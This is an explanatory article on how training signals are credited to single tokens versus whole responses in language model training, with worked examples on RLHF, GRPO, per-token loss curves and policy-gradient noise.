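# Single Tokens and Whole Responses as Units of Credit in Language Model Training and Analysis

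## What does it mean to give credit to a token or to a whole response?

A large language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a special end token. People mostly judge the whole response, for example by whether the proof holds or the code runs. To train a model on those judgments, someone has to decide which tokens get the credit or the blame.

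Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) describes it as the question of how to distribute a training signal over the individual decisions that produced it. The problem was milder when responses were shorter. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, puts the typical response in the early days of training from human feedback at about 500 tokens. Solutions to hard competition problems can run past 30,000, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averages about 23,000 on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. Often the only feedback on all those tokens is whether the final answer was right.

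### Prefixes and the chain rule

The prompt is the text a user supplies, and the response is the full sequence of tokens the model generates for it. Reinforcement learning papers often call the response a "trajectory". The prefix at any point is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The model's probabilities depend on the prefix, so the same token can be nearly certain in one place and very unlikely in another.

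The chain rule of probability connects the single steps to the whole. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt is "What is 2 + 3?" and the response is "It is 5", three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 (leaving out the end token). The probability of the response is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. In natural logarithms, the three tokens contribute −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, which add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36. The sum is also more practical to work with when responses are long. A response of 1,000 tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶ but a log-probability of −105.

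The identity is exact, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of language model training, builds the basic training loss from it. The sum splits up the probability of a response, but not its quality. In the example, "It" accounts for about two thirds of the total (0.69 out of 1.02) only because the model could easily have begun with another word, while the correctness of the answer depends on "5".

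### Reward, advantage, entropy and divergence

A reward is a numerical score for something the model did. An outcome reward is a score for a finished response, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

An advantage compares a reward with a baseline, which is the reward one would have expected anyway. Suppose the model generates four responses to one maths problem and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average of 0.25 is the baseline, so the correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. A single token can have an advantage too. If the model would succeed 60% of the time from the current prefix and 70% of the time after adding a certain token, that token has an advantage of 0.1. The four rewards are known, but the 60% and 70% must be estimated because they are averages over possible continuations, most of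 which the model never generates.

Token entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. It equals −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. If they have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06. Entropy depends on the model's probabilities at that position, not on which token is sampled, so sampling the 1% token does not raise it.

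Divergence measures how far two models' next-token probabilities differ after the same prefix. The usual version is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the probability one model gives a token and q is the probability the other gives it. If a trained model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the model it started from gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so their order matters.

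### The stages of training

Pretraining trains the model to predict each next token in a large collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same kind of prediction to example responses, so the model learns to answer questions and follow instructions. Preference training uses judgments about which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a separate reward model on those judgments first, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the pairs directly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judgment with an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution.

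### Three meanings of "unit"

Saying that a method works "at the token level" can mean that each token gets its own feedback, that each token has its own weight in the update, or that researchers measured what individual tokens do. Researchers can make each of these choices separately, and RLHF is a good example.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, treats each exchange as a short episode. The model receives a customer's prompt and produces a response, the reward model gives the whole response one score, and the episode ends. OpenAI's researchers also add a penalty at every token for drifting from the fine-tuned model they started with, so some of the feedback applies to individual tokens.

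For the update, InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm with an extra value network that, as Lambert explains, predicts at each token the reward still to come. This produces a separate advantage for each token, although no person judged individual tokens. The network learns to make these predictions from the scores of many whole responses, and they can be wrong. To find out whether the training had helped, the researchers had people rate whole responses.

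So RLHF can correctly be called both a response-level and a token-level method. Lambert describes it both ways, in a chapter on what RLHF is for and in a chapter on how to code it. He also uses the standard terms for the two views: a "bandit" problem, where the whole response is one action with one reward, and a Markov decision process, where each token is an action and the prefix is the state.

The other stages combine the three choices differently. GRPO, in the last row, stands for group relative policy optimization, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. It computes advantages by comparing several responses to one prompt, as in the four-response example above.

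| Stage | Feedback arrives for | Credit in the update | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | each token | the same loss rule at every token | prediction loss, benchmark answers |
| Supervised fine-tuning | each token of an example response | the same loss rule at every token | whole responses |
| RLHF with PPO | a whole response, plus a penalty at each token | a separate advantage for each token | whole responses |
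| RLVR with GRPO | a whole response | one advantage for all tokens of a response | final answers |

Response-level feedback is common because, as *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) points out, deciding whether a response is useful often requires judging it in context, and there is not much a person could sensibly say about the seventh token alone. Some researchers use intermediate units, collecting human feedback on each sentence or training process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. But giving tokens a shared score does not make them equally worth reinforcing, and the same paper starts from this problem.

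A token's weight in training depends on how the loss is averaged as well as on the advantage, and the averaging doesn't change the feedback. Lambert gives an example of two responses, one of four tokens and one of seven, that have the same advantage. Standard GRPO first averages the loss within each response, which gives each token of the short response a gradient of 0.25 and each token of the long one 0.14. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, instead pools all the tokens in the batch, so each token counts equally and the longer response has more influence in total.

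Another weight corrects for how the model has changed, usually only a little, since it generated the responses. This weight is the ratio of the probability under the current model to the probability under the older one. According to *HISPO* (2026), GRPO and DAPO use a separate ratio for each token, whereas group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If two tokens have ratios of 1.2 and 0.9, GRPO weights them by 1.2 and 0.9, and GSPO weights both by about 1.04. GSPO still updates every token, but with the same correction throughout a response.

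*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward", which seems too strong as a general rule. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same team at Alibaba, shows that a token-level objective approximates the response-level one as long as the older and the current model are close. If two tokens have ratios of 1.01 and 1.02, the exact ratio for the response is their product, 1.0302, and the approximation is 1 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 1.03. The approximation gets worse as the models drift apart, so the mismatch in units causes an error that can be kept small, and it does not by itself make the method unsound.

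Claims about tokens can easily go beyond what was measured. The GSPO paper tests its method on the 2024 AIME by averaging the success rate over 32 attempts per problem. This is a reasonable test of whether a training method works, but it can't show which tokens were responsible, because many different ways of weighting tokens could raise the same success rate. To measure one token's effect, researchers have to return to the prefix, substitute another token, let the model continue from both versions and compare the average rewards. Zhang stresses that the result depends on the replacement token and on the model that writes the rest, so "credit" has no definite value without a stated comparison. On this view, scores from reward models and value networks are only proxies until someone has checked them against such reruns or something equivalent.

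### A two-token example

A hypothetical model whose responses have only two tokens illustrates the difficulty. The first token is a or b, each with a probability of 0.5. The response succeeds with a probability of 0.8 after a and 0.2 after b. The second token is c or d, each with a probability of 0.5 regardless of the first token, and it has no effect on success. For example, a could represent a promising method for a maths problem and b a poor one, while c and d could be the synonyms "so" and "thus". The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

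| Response | Probability of the response | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| a, c | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| a, d | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| b, c | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| b, d | 0.25 | 0.2 |

How much credit should a, b, c and d get?

Most people would want a to gain, b to lose, and c and d to get nothing. How much a should gain and b should lose is less obvious, since one could compare a with b or with the model's usual mixture of the two. Entropy is 0.69 at both positions, so it does not help find the token that matters. A trainer also does not see the table. Suppose the model produces b and then c, and the response succeeds, as it does one time in five. The trainer sees only a reward of 1 for the pair, which does not show that b made success less likely or that c made no difference.

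## What does splitting the training loss by token reveal?

The trainer in the two-token example had one reward for two choices. Pretraining is easier in this respect, because the training text contains the right answer at every position. A model's loss at a position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next in the text. A probability of 0.05, for example, means a loss of 3.0. The loss of a training run is the average over all n tokens:

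L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n

If "It is 5" from the earlier example were a line of training text, its three token losses of 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11 would average to 0.34. Because the average is computed from the token losses, nobody has to decide how to divide it among the tokens. Researchers can therefore save copies of a model during training (checkpoints), run each copy on the same text and track the loss on a single token throughout training. A single token here means one occurrence with its own prefix, so the word "bank" in two different sentences counts as two tokens with separate loss histories.

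Over much of training, the average loss closely follows a power law, L(t) = C·t^(−α) + E, where t can stand for training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model. E is a floor, and researchers fit C and α to the data. They call these relationships scaling laws and use them to plan large training runs. The regularity of the average does not imply that the loss on each token follows a similar gentle curve.

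### How steps can add up to a smooth curve

Suppose the loss on each of three tokens, A, B and C, falls from 3 to near 0 with the same S-shaped drop. The drop is centred on step 20,000 for A, 40,000 for B and 60,000 for C.

| Training step | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| 10,000 | 2.64 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
| 20,000 | 1.50 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 2.48 |
| 30,000 | 0.36 | 2.64 | 2.99 | 2.00 |
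| 40,000 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 2.95 | 1.50 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 2.64 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.52 |
| 70,000 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 80,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

B's loss falls by 2.28 between steps 30,000 and 50,000 and hardly changes before step 20,000 or after step 60,000. The average, shown in the last column, falls almost linearly from step 20,000 to step 60,000, by about 0.5 every 10,000 steps. The same averages could come from all three tokens improving steadily together.

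### Early work on single tokens

Some of the first work of this kind grouped tokens by position. Tokens late in a text are usually easier to predict than early ones because the model has more context to use. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured this effect as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means the model makes better use of what came before. In models with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared during a short period early in training, when the overall loss curve also showed a visible bump.

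The team, from the AI company Anthropic, also tracked individual tokens. They picked 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and recorded every checkpoint's loss on each one, which gave a list of 10,000 numbers per checkpoint. They then used principal component analysis, a standard way of reducing many dimensions to a few, to plot each list as a point on a two-dimensional map and trace the paths that different models took. Two checkpoints with the same average loss can be far apart on the map if they are good at different tokens.

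During the bump, the models formed induction heads, which are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. For example, after "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once, a second "Mrs" makes "Dalloway" more likely. When the researchers disabled these heads in small models, much of the benefit of context disappeared. For large models, they had mainly correlational evidence, which they call circumstantial.

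Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason why sudden gains on particular tokens should add up to a power law in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that predicting text takes many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful quanta first. The kth quantum matters for a fraction of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Word frequencies have a similar distribution, in which a few words are very common and most are rare.

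Suppose a token's loss is high until the model learns the quantum it depends on, and low afterwards. Once the model has learned the first m quanta, only the tokens that depend on later ones still have the high loss. Their share is the sum of pₖ over all k greater than m, which is roughly proportional to m^(−α). The average loss is therefore

L ≈ E + C·m^(−α)

where E is the low loss. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, m grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the loss follows a power law in size. The team measured an exponent of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open models. At that rate, ten times as many parameters remove about 17% of the loss above the floor.

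The mechanism works in a toy problem that the team built to have the right structure. The problem has 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law. In each subtask, the network must determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, and the average loss over all of them followed a power law.

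Michaud and colleagues found a less clear pattern in real text when they recorded the losses of Pythia models from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 contributed the most to the average. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, as the simple theory requires, but for most it improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on many. Allowing for polygenic tokens makes the hypothesis fit these results but also makes it hard to refute, because enough small steps can imitate any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They add that some of the sharp drops could be noise, which several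 training runs at each size would help to rule out.

To look for quanta more directly, they grouped tokens by gradient. A token's gradient describes how its loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, so if two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably uses similar mechanisms to predict them. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model already predicted well and sorted them into 400 clusters. One cluster contained continuations of numerical sequences, which follow the same rule even though the tokens differ. The theory predicts that cluster sizes should fall off with a slope of about −1.08, and they measured −1.24 with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it. The clustering also puts each token in only one group, which does not match the finding that most tokens seem to depend on several quanta.

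### Training on some of the tokens

If tokens improve at such different times, training on all of them equally may waste effort. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. They measured the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens after every billion training tokens, and then sorted the held-out tokens into four groups.

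| Loss over the run | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| Falling | 26% |
| Rising | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

TinyLlama had already been pretrained, so it could predict half of the tokens from the start. Its predictions clearly improved on only about a quarter of the tokens, and got worse on about one in eight. The authors suspect that many of the tokens whose loss stayed high are inherently unpredictable, such as a username on a maths forum.

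High loss alone is therefore a poor guide to which tokens the model should train on next. The team's method, Selective Language Modeling, compares the model in training with a reference model trained on a smaller set of high-quality text. A token's excess loss is its loss under the model in training minus its loss under the reference model. If a username has losses of 5.0 and 4.8 under the two models, and the word "perpendicular" in a geometry lesson has losses of 2.0 and 0.5, their excess losses are 0.2 and 1.5. The model has more to gain from training on "perpendicular", even though the username is harder to predict.

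In each batch, the method gives a weight of 1 to the tokens with the highest excess loss (60% of all tokens for TinyLlama) and a weight of 0 to the rest. The model still reads every token as part of the prefix, so the method does not shorten the text that the model has to process. The choice to weight tokens without shortening the text comes up again in reinforcement learning.

TinyLlama's average accuracy on nine mathematical tests was 21.6% with ordinary training and 38.1% with token selection. For Mistral-7B, a larger model, the averages were 55.8% and 66.2%. It is unclear whether selecting tokens caused most of these gains, because the reference model was trained on 500 million tokens of curated mathematical text, some of it written by GPT models, and the ordinary run did not use this text even indirectly.

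In another experiment, which helps separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the same web pages as the main model, so it had no better data to draw on. Average accuracy on six of the tests rose by at most 3.3 points, from 21.5% to 24.8%, compared with 22.6 points on the same tests with the curated reference model. The comparison is loose because they also changed how they scored tokens, using the reference model's own loss and entropy instead of excess loss. Still, selection seems to help a little by itself and a lot when it brings in information about what good mathematical text looks like.

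Selection also raised the loss on the ignored tokens considerably, while the test results improved. So a lower average loss over all tokens is the wrong goal, at least for someone who mostly cares about mathematics.

### When does a model learn each token?

Olsson and Michaud and their colleagues had shown that averages can hide sudden changes, but it was still unclear whether such changes explain the scaling laws of large models trained on ordinary data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, tried to settle this in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They considered three explanations for the power law. It might come from some part of the training process, such as the optimiser or noise. Each token's loss might follow its own power law. Or the losses of different tokens might drop at different times, as those of A, B and C do in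 the table above.

The raw curves already favour different timing. When the team repeated a run with other random seeds, the same tokens dropped at about the same points, which speaks against noise as the main cause. The individual curves did not look like power laws either. They tended to stay high, fall within a limited period and then stay low. The team fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to each token:

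ℓ(t) ≈ f + Δ·[1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here τ is the learning time, the middle of the drop. The sharpness λ sets how quickly the loss drops, Δ is the size of the drop and f is the final loss. In the example, every token has Δ = 3, f = 0 and λ = 0.2 per thousand steps, and the learning times are 20, 40 and 60 thousand steps.

A token's loss falls fastest at its learning time, at a rate of Δλ/4, and much more slowly before and after. Plotted against training time, this rate forms a single hump, which Wang and colleagues call a learning pulse. At step 40,000 in the example, B's loss falls by 0.15 per thousand steps and A's and C's by about 0.01 each, so B accounts for nearly 90% of the progress then.

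If all pulses had the same shape, one could rebuild the speed of the whole run from two ingredients. One is g, the average pulse after shifting every token's pulse so that its centre is at zero. The other is p(τ), which describes how many tokens have each learning time and which the team calls the learning-time spectrum. Placing a copy of the pulse at every learning time and adding the copies up gives

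−dL/dt ≈ ∫ p(τ)·g(t − τ) dτ

Mathematicians call this operation a convolution. In the example, the average fell in a nearly straight line because the learning times were evenly spaced. For the average to follow a power law, many tokens must have early learning times and progressively fewer must have later ones.

The team tested the formula with training steps, data and model size in turn as the horizontal axis, in over 110 runs.

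| Horizontal axis | Runs | Model size | Training data per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1 main run, 2 repeats | 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens in the main run |
| Amount of data | 50 | 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 | about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens |

The largest model in this list, with 6 billion parameters, was trained on only a thirtieth as much text as the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had the longest run. On all three axes, the spectrum had a long tail close to a power law, and the rebuilt speed of improvement closely matched the measured one. In smaller checks with a 19-million-parameter model and several combinations of data and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the formula accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variance in this speed.

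The order of learning is also plausible. On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages earliest and tokens of computer code latest. It learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a few preceding words before tokens that required hundreds.

An experiment with artificial data gives more direct evidence that the spectrum shapes the curve. The researchers trained small models on arithmetic expressions with one to ten operations and counted only the loss on the final answer. When all lengths were equally common, the average loss fell in a nearly straight line and showed no clear power law. The models learned short expressions first and long ones last. Nobody can set the difficulty of tokens this way in natural text, so the evidence there is a good fit rather than an experimental manipulation.

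Without the raw curves, I would argue that the close fits support stepwise learning of single tokens less strongly than they seem to. If pulses are narrow compared with the whole run, their sum mostly reproduces the spectrum, whatever their exact shape. The average pulse for each kind of text had almost the same shape as the overall average, but these are averages over many tokens, and individual tokens could still have two drops or a slow decline. The paper uses the sigmoid to extract the main drop from noisy data and does not claim that learning follows it exactly.

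This matters for the disagreement with Michaud and colleagues, who saw most tokens improve at several model sizes. The measurements may explain part of the difference, since Michaud and colleagues compared only a handful of models, and a fit that allows one drop per token cannot detect two. The theories also differ. Wang and colleagues suggest that a token becomes easy only when the model has learned the last regularity needed to predict it, which would produce one late drop. In the polygenic picture, each quantum lowers the loss a little by itself, which would produce several drops.

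The team also tried to use learning times to speed up training. They estimated the learning times of a billion tokens with a 290-million-parameter model, then ranked the training samples by how many of their tokens had learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the high-ranking samples and fewer of the low-ranking ones, the validation loss fell 11% faster. They adjusted the mix of whole samples because the model has to process a token's entire prefix to predict it. The result therefore supports choosing data by when its tokens become learnable, but the experiment did not test weighting individual tokens.

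In the arithmetic task, each sample has only one token that counts, so weighting a sample is the same as weighting a token. When the researchers moved 10 percentage points of the sampling probability to examples that the model was about to learn, the model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. Learning times moved earlier, while the pulses stayed about the same height. The gain on real text was much smaller, perhaps partly because samples there mix tokens with very different learning times.

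### Splitting the loss of a single token

Even a single token's loss can depend on several skills. To predict the 8 in 147 + 238 = 385, a model has to add 4 and 3 and carry a 1 from the ones column. A model that assigns equal probability to all ten digits has a loss of 2.30. One that can add digits but not carry would split its probability between 7 and 8, and since random digits produce a carry 45% of the time, its loss on the 8 would be about 0.80. Learning to carry would bring the loss close to zero. The loss curve would drop in two steps if the model learned the two skills far apart in time, but it could look like one gradual decline if the learning periods overlapped.

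Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for such cases, called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). It treats the model's parameters as coordinates of a point in a space with millions of dimensions. Training moves the point, and one can split any movement into parts along chosen directions at right angles to each other, as one can split a walk into its northward and eastward parts. For a short movement, the change in a token's loss is approximately

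change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss along the direction) × (distance moved along it)

Suppose the slopes of a token's loss along two directions are −3 and +2, and the model moves 0.1 along each. The first movement contributes −0.3 to the change in loss and the second contributes +0.2, but the total shows only a fall of 0.1. A running total of the contributions along one direction over the whole run gives a separate curve for that token and direction.

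The choice of directions matters because there are infinitely many. At regular intervals, the researchers looked for the direction in which the model's average loss curved most sharply, excluding those they had already found. They discarded directions along which the average loss rose over the run, since these probably reflected back-and-forth movement. POLCA also corrects for curvature, though the results were similar without this correction. Finally, an algorithm grouped tokens whose loss curves along the same direction had similar shapes.

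The main test used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers, and the researchers tracked the loss on 5,000 output digits. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves largely recovered their position in the answer, but not whether they involved a carry. Grouping them by their loss curves along single directions recovered both.

| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a "hidden breakthrough" |
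|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each token | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by single parameters | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss split along random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

POLCA's figure for carries is the best result from up to 50 directions, while the ordinary loss had only one attempt, and the researchers tuned the grouping on this task. This makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it is, but the split by single parameters also had 50 attempts and did clearly worse. POLCA's best group contained only about 74% of the carries that the algorithm had assigned to any group.

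The researchers count a group as having a hidden breakthrough if its curves accelerate most, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss has levelled off. Even a gentle curve has a point where it accelerates most, so the 35.5% is the share of groups whose main change came late and does not measure how abrupt that change was. The evidence for abruptness is in the plotted curves, some of which change suddenly along one direction while the group's ordinary loss stays smooth.

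Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss for noun phrases that rename something just mentioned and the loss for similar phrases in lists moved in opposite directions. These groups are only suggestive, because nobody knows the true list of skills behind Wikipedia to check them against, as was possible with the carries, and the researchers refined the labels by hand. Both models are tiny, and the method needs frequent checkpoints and heavy computation that would be difficult to manage for a large one.

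### From a token's loss to a skill

When a token's loss falls, the model has become better at predicting that token after the same prefix. If the fall recurs at the same point in repeated runs, it is probably more than noise. But the loss curve does not identify what the model learned, since digits with and without a carry had similar ordinary losses. A flat curve is also ambiguous, because a gain along one direction can cancel a setback along another.

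A model can have a high loss on a token for reasons other than a missing skill. A model that can add may still have a high loss on "5" because it assigned more probability to "five", and mathematical skill would not help it predict a username. A token can also have a low loss for reasons unrelated to the skill being studied, such as when the answer appeared earlier in the text and the model only has to copy it.

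To connect a fall in loss to a skill, researchers need a second kind of evidence. They can vary the problem, for example by changing one digit so that a sum no longer needs a carry, and see whether the model still succeeds. Or they can disable the part of the model they think is responsible, as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads, and check whether the loss rises again on the tokens that should depend on that part but not on others.

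## How does one reward for a whole response reach its tokens?

Reinforcement learning provides a single reward for the whole response, rather than the right next token at every position. The common algorithms apply this reward to every token, including tokens that had nothing to do with the outcome. The resulting errors cancel out over many responses, but slowly.

### The objective in RLHF

RLHF looks for a model that gets high scores from the reward model without drifting far from a reference model, which is usually the fine-tuned model that training started from. For a prompt x and a response y, the total reward is

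R(y) = r(x, y) − β · log[p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, p_ref is the probability under the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is called the log-ratio of the response. Its average over the model's own responses is the KL divergence from the reference model. By the chain rule, it is also the sum of the log-ratios of the individual tokens, so the penalty splits by token even though the score does not.

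Suppose the trained model gives the three tokens of "It is 5" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reference model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. Only "is" has become more likely, with a log-ratio of log 2 = 0.69. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.07 at "is" and zero at the other two tokens. If the response scores 1, its total reward is 0.93. A token that has become less likely has a negative log-ratio, so it gets a small bonus.

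PPO assigns the score for a whole response to its end token, and all other tokens receive only the KL penalty, as *Back to Basics* (2024) explains. The end token gets the score because the response is complete at that point, not because that token caused the success.

Lambert describes two other ways to handle the penalty. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a simpler method with no value network, adds up the token penalties and subtracts the sum from the score, so all tokens share the result. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term instead of including it in the reward. Many RLVR projects drop the penalty, so the reward is one number per response.

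### From one reward to many gradients

The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. For one prompt, the average reward J is the sum of p(y | x) · R(y) over all possible responses, and its gradient is

∇J = Σ ∇p(y | x) · R(y)

Nobody can add up all possible responses, so trainers need a version that they can estimate from samples. The derivative of a logarithm provides one. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, one can replace ∇p with p · ∇log p:

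∇J = Σ p(y | x) · R(y) · ∇log p(y | x)

This is an average over the responses that the model generates, so a batch of samples gives an estimate of it. The chain rule then splits log p(y | x) into its tokens:

∇J = average of R(y) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), with gₜ = ∇log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each gₜ points in the direction that makes token t more likely after its prefix, and the same R(y) multiplies all of them. Researchers call this the policy gradient, and the simplest algorithm that uses it is REINFORCE. The derivation involves no approximation. (In RLHF, R also depends on the parameters through the penalty, but the extra term averages to zero.)

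Trainers usually subtract a baseline B from the reward. After any prefix, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so

Σ p(v) · ∇log p(v) = Σ ∇p(v) = 0

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A number that is the same for every possible next token therefore has no effect on the average gradient, and R can become R − B, the advantage of the response.

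The baseline must not depend on the response it is applied to. RLOO therefore uses the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, this gives advantages of 1, −0.33, −0.33 and −0.33. GRPO includes each response in its own baseline, which gives 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25 before any further scaling. As Lambert shows, the two methods differ at this stage only by a constant factor, which is three quarters in this example.

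### Why the shared credit is right on average

Consider all the responses that begin with a prefix s and continue with a token v. Their rewards vary because the rest of the text varies. Let Q(s, v) be their average reward and V(s) the average reward from s before the next token is known. The average gradient at this position is then

Σ p(v | s) · [Q(s, v) − B] · ∇log p(v | s) = Σ p(v | s) · [Q(s, v) − V(s)] · ∇log p(v | s)

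The two brackets differ by V(s) − B, which has no effect because it is the same for every v. The bracket on the right is the token's advantage. REINFORCE never computes this advantage, but on average its updates are the same as if it used it.

In the two-token example, half of all responses succeed, so the baseline is 0.5. Responses that start with a succeed 80% of the time, so a gets an average credit of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, and b gets −0.3. The second token c follows a and b equally often, so its average credit is 0. When the response b, c succeeds, b gets an undeserved +0.5, but four out of five such responses fail and give it −0.5.

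After the prefix a, c and d both have an average credit of +0.3. This equal credit leaves their probabilities unchanged, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 and only a difference in credit can raise one and lower the other.

### How fast the noise shrinks

No single response gives c the correct credit. A success gives it +0.5 and a failure gives it −0.5, with equal probability. The average over n independent responses that contain c has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. For a, the standard deviation is 0.4/√n.

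| Responses containing the token | Average credit of a | Average credit of c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0 ± 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.30 ± 0.20 | 0 ± 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.30 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.30 ± 0.04 | 0 ± 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 ± 0.004 | 0 ± 0.005 |

Halving the noise takes four times as many responses. Long responses are noisier because they contain more irrelevant tokens like c. If a response had 999 such tokens instead of one, and each affected different parameters, the variance of the whole update would be roughly 600 times as large (0.16 + 999 × 0.25, compared with 0.16 + 0.25), and it would take roughly 600 times as many responses to bring it back down.

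Real tokens share parameters, so the actual growth could differ. He, Luo and colleagues (2025) checked this in *VL Norm* using Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. They generated 128 responses to one maths question, computed the gradient of each and measured its squared distance from the average gradient. In the part of the last layer that they plotted, this squared distance grew roughly in proportion to response length.

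A better baseline reduces the noise only a little. After the prefix a, the ideal baseline is 0.8, so c would get +0.2 after a success and −0.8 after a failure. The typical size of its credit falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Removing the noise entirely would require knowing that c's own advantage is zero. Some methods try to estimate separate credit for each token or step.

### Clipping and the standard deviation

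GRPO departs from the exact policy gradient in several ways, one of which is dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model answers two questions eight times each, and gets the first right once and the second right four times.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantages before division | Advantages after division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88 and −0.13 | +2.65 and −0.38 |
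| 4 | +0.50 and −0.50 | +1.00 and −1.00 |

Summed over all eight responses, the absolute values give the first question 44% of the second's weight before the division and 66% after it. The division therefore shifts weight towards questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or right. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") leaves it out. Lambert notes a drawback to omitting it, because a hard question that the model solved only once may be especially worth learning from. The division scales every token in the group by the same factor, so it changes how much weight each question gets but not how that weight is split among its tokens.

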